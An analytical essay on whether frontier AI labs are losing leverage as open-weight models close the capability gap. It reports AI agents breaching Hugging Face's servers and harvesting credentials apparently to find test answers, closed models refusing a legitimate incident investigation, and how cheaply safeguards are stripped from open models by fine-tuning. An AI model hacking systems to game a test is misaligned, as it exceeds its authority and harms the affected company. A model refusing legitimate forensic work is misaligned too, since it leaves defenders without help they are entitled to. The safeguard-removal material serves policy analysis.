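Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by a system of AI agents, which used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They worked out the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of days.

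Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with closed models. This meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 in-house instead, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company. The attacking agents turned out to belong to OpenAI and had been looking for the answers to a test.

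Hugging Face writes that the episode isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. Few defenders are as well placed to do this as Hugging Face. GLM-5.2 is as large as GLM-5.3, so a company dealing with a break-in can easily pay for the chips to run it, but most individuals can't.

The case is evidence about open weights more than about cheap fine-tuning. Hugging Face names Z.ai's original release and mentions no retuning, so the model apparently did the work as Z.ai had trained it.

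### What a refusal costs the user

A lab's leverage over a user is how much worse off the user is when the lab's model refuses. Suppose the log analysis takes 6 hours with a willing closed model, 9 hours with an open one (including setup) and 72 hours by hand. A refusal then adds 66 hours to the investigator's work if no open model exists, but only 3 if one does. The open model reduces the lab's leverage by over 95%, even though the closed model behaves the same in both cases.

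Users have a reason to switch models only when they want something their current model won't give. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion and gets a bland, neutral answer hasn't been refused anything, and may never learn that another model would have taken a side. A lab's influence over such a person comes from its model being the default, and that influence can last even when equally good substitutes are free.

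### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of progress, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar comparisons for several skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the British government's estimate for cyberattacks. 凤凰网 gives the range from Hugging Face's autumn report, and Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can finish.

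| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | 3 |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | 6 |
| 凤凰网 | General ability | 2 to 5 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Semafor | Cyberattacks, August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattacks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
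| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind their best work is probably longer.

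Mozilla's figure comes from tests in which the difficulty of a task is the time it takes a skilled person. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

$$5.5\times\log_2 1.74\approx 4.4\ \text{months}$$

Mozilla found that open models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is unreliable, because Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag was around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

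An average also hides large differences between tasks. On one software-engineering test, according to 凤凰网, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the problems, Claude Fable 5 solved 70% and the leading model 74%. On a test of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most open models under 10%. In professional office work, Mozilla puts Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that every benchmark is a product of its era, so a single set of tests can't measure the gap over several years.

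A lead in capability gives frontier labs leverage over dangerous or difficult work, but almost none over opinions. A biologist who needs the best scientific model still loses a lot if OpenAI or Anthropic refuses to help. Someone who wants an essay against abortion can use a weaker model, because models with 8 billion parameters could write one years ago.

### Price and routed traffic

Open models are usually much cheaper. Fable 5's list price is $50 per million output tokens, about eleven times GLM-5.2's $4.40. Price per token exaggerates the saving if a cheaper model needs more tokens or more attempts. On the software-engineering test, Fable 5 cost $13.41 per task, about three times GLM-5.3's $3.99. When GLM-5.2 came out, it ranked third among all available models on one widely used index, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, so its buyers weren't giving up much quality.

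Developers are using open-weight models more. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that routes developers' requests to many different models. Open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026, their first majority (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Mozilla reports that on OpenRouter, a similar service, DeepSeek overtook Google in requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter that month had open weights, and Chinese companies made seven of those eight.

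These routing services attract people who like to compare and switch models, the customers over whom a lab has the least leverage. A company with an Anthropic contract sends its requests directly to Anthropic, and a person using the ChatGPT app doesn't go through a router either. Counting tokens also overstates the commercial share of cheap models. If closed models cost ten times as much per token, the open models' 56% of Vercel's tokens would account for only about 11% of the spending.

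Open models do have heavy use outside the routers. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks AI alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Although the two figures are some months apart and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT, they suggest that open models are used for more than hobby projects.

Most developers also don't rely only on closed models or only on open ones. In the SlashData survey described earlier, only 21% used closed models alone, and just 17% named poor model performance as an obstacle to using open ones. Companies choose closed models partly for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, such as security certificates and compliance with health-privacy law, which Mozilla says come as standard. These give a lab some leverage too, though a hosting company can offer them for an open model.

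### The people who keep the defaults

Most of the public encounters AI through a closed assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, and that they sent 18 billion messages a week. If each message and its answer total 1,000 tokens, that is 2.6 trillion tokens a day, about a sixteenth of what Fireworks AI now handles.

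Token counts are a poor measure of influence over people. An AI agent can use millions of tokens to repair a program without expressing a view, while a few hundred can contain advice on whether to leave a marriage. ChatGPT's conversations probably have more effect on whose values people encounter than a far larger volume of automated coding.

People also seem to keep the default settings. In August 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that fewer than 1% of free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. After GPT-5 began choosing for them when to reason, the share rose to 7%. These figures are about a technical setting rather than a model's values, and some free users may not have known they had a choice. But people who don't select a reasoning model to get better answers are unlikely to install a retuned version of Qwen because they prefer its politics.

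This is the labs' most durable advantage, because it doesn't depend on being ahead. But a lab can still lose its users to a more agreeable rival, and a phone maker or messaging company could give hundreds of millions of people an open model they didn't choose.

### Lab models as graders

Labs also influence models they never see, because tuners often have a lab's model write or grade their training data. Zephyr learned from GPT-4's ratings, and the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on WildChat picked up an OpenAI model's caution about politics.

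Preference training can magnify a grader's slant. Suppose a tuner has many pairs in which one answer supports immigration and the other opposes it, and the grader picks the supportive answer 60% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's own preference matches that rate:

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)=0.6\quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho_w-\rho_l=\frac{\ln(0.6/0.4)}{0.1}\approx 4.05$$

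Here w is the supportive answer, l is the opposing one, and β is 0.1. The odds of writing the supportive answer grow by a factor of e^4.05, or about 58, so a model that began by writing the two equally often would now write the supportive one 98% of the time. A mild preference in the grader can therefore, in principle, become a strong one in the model, though real training usually stops well short of this ideal case and most pairs in standard datasets don't differ in values at all.

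A lab can't direct this influence. A tuner who notices the slant can tell the grader which answers to prefer, as Rozado did when he prompted GPT-3.5 for partisan text. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models, but they can't easily see what a customer does with it. Open models can now do the grading too. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones three to one. If the people who build public datasets also choose open models, future variants will inherit more of their habits from Qwen or DeepSeek and fewer from GPT.

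### Behaviour documents that anyone can copy

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both companies have released these documents into the public domain, so anyone fine-tuning a model can use the text, change it, or sell a model trained on it without asking permission.

A tuner could use the constitution as instructions for writing training data, as Kutasov and colleagues did when they had Claude rewrite example answers to fit it. An open model could do the rewriting instead. The tuner could also edit the document first, keeping the passages on honesty but replacing those on political even-handedness with a party manifesto, and then generate preference pairs from the result. Judging by Li and colleagues' experiments with such documents, an edit like this could well change the resulting model's values.

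Publishing a document therefore spreads a lab's way of thinking about behaviour more reliably than it spreads the lab's conclusions. There are no figures on how many tuners use either text. For small projects, using a few thousand ready-made preference pairs is less work than turning a long document into examples.

### Releasing open models

Labs can also compete to supply the model that others fine-tune. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Because it could not withdraw the models once they were out, it first tested how dangerous someone else could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating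 a threat and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model to solve security puzzles as an agent.

The most dangerous version OpenAI could make still performed worse than o3, a closed model that the company didn't rate as highly dangerous in either field. OpenAI's version was slightly better at biology than the open models then available, but didn't advance the state of the art much. OpenAI concluded that releasing the model would add little risk.

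This is a far better test than asking the unmodified model for something dangerous and recording that it refuses. But it covered only two fields, and a group with more time or a better method might get further. The comparison with existing open models also gets easier to pass as those models improve, so each release can be only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total increase over two years is large. Wallace and colleagues were testing for dangerous skills, so their result doesn't tell us whether a retuned gpt-oss would give slanted political advice.

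Meta, Nvidia and Amazon, like OpenAI, have released open models. According to 凤凰网, Meta's Muse Glimmer has had 1.25 million downloads and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 2.44 million. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it as the best American open model, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that publishes a popular model chooses the refusals and habits that people who fine-tune it will pass on unless they take care to change them. By publishing the model, it gives up the ability to prevent those changes.

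### Safeguards that survive tuning

That exchange would be less one-sided if tuners couldn't remove a model's safeguards so easily. The November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments, lists better selection of training data as one of the recent advances in making models resistant to misuse. If a model's training data contains nothing about a dangerous subject, a tuner can't get that knowledge from the model just by suppressing its refusals.

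O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering the data for some of them to remove text that would help someone make a biological weapon. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, as an attacker might. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which developers apply after pretraining.

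That attack is still inexpensive. By the same calculation as for the 60,000-pair preference run, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes under nine hours on one H100 and costs about $26. The result shows that filtering can defeat someone with a few dollars and the right data, but a determined group could spend a thousand times as much. The harder part might be finding 300 million tokens of expert text on the subject.

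The researchers also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Since many people now run models as agents with web access, filtering protects best against users who have neither the knowledge nor a way to look it up.

Methods that skip the filtering have had less encouraging results. In 2024 Qi, Wei and colleagues showed that small changes to an attack could undo safeguards that had looked durable in their developers' own tests. More recently, outsiders stripped the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a full-scale model, within days of its release.

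Filtering pretraining data also does little to control most of the values discussed so far. A developer can leave out instructions for growing a pathogen, but a model that has never read an argument about abortion or Taiwan would be useless for ordinary conversation. Hacking falls in between, because the knowledge that lets a model attack a server is close to what Hugging Face needed to understand an attack on its own servers. Developers might instead use pretraining to instil good habits along with knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, and that part of the benefit survived ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning deliberately aimed at the opposite behaviour would be a harder test.

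Only the company that pretrains a model can use these methods on it. A frontier lab can protect its own open releases this way, but it can't filter Qwen's training data.

### Alibaba and the other base-model makers

The companies whose open models people build on now have some of the influence that closed labs have lost. Alibaba has published more than 460 models, according to Fortune. Its Qwen models had 2.05 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face, more than three times the combined total for Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million). Chinese models made up 41% of all downloads in the year before Hugging Face published its spring report.

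At the largest sizes, tuners have had few alternatives to Chinese models. 华尔街见闻 reports that in five of those seven months, the biggest original open model from an American organisation had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the biggest Chinese one each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. An American company that wanted to retune a very large model would usually have started from a Chinese one, including whatever its maker had trained it to say about Taiwan.

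Most derivatives of Qwen keep its defaults because their makers only wanted to shrink the model or improve it at a task such as reading invoices. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, therefore has the same kind of influence over their users that OpenAI has over people who never change a setting. Many of these users have never heard of Alibaba, since applications rarely advertise their base model.

Alibaba can't enforce those defaults, however, since even a short system prompt can override some of them. But it can decide whether to release another open model, and how good that model will be. It already sells some models only through its own servers, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, according to Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek raised its output price two- to fivefold in August, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Anyone with the chips can host DeepSeek's models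 more cheaply, but only the ones it has released.

### Whether leverage is dissolving or moving

One argument that frontier labs are losing control is that a base-model maker can do little once the weights are out. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to reject attack logs as Anthropic's models did, Hugging Face could still have removed the refusals or downloaded a version without them. It couldn't do the same with Anthropic's model because Anthropic ran it. On this view, each user with enough chips now decides what a model will refuse, where a few labs used to decide for everyone.

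People who think the leverage is moving can answer that very few users decide how their model behaves. Most take the model that is cheapest or easiest to install, and its maker has already made that decision. Even Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 without retuning it, replacing Anthropic's judgement about what counts as misuse with Z.ai's, which happened to suit the job. If most of the world's applications end up using Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, three Chinese companies will determine how software behaves for people who have never chosen a Chinese model, and Chinese law will shape some of that behaviour.

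The evidence suggests that frontier labs are losing most of their leverage over users who deliberately try to remove a model's refusals, since doing so with open weights costs at most a few thousand dollars. Among developers, influence through default behaviour is shifting to the makers of base models. It has barely shifted among the general public, who still mostly use closed assistants. Frontier labs also have a few months in which only their models can do certain things. That is long enough to warn software makers about a new kind of attack and let them repair their systems, as Anthropic tried to do by holding back Mythos, but much too short to settle what AI models in general will agree to do.
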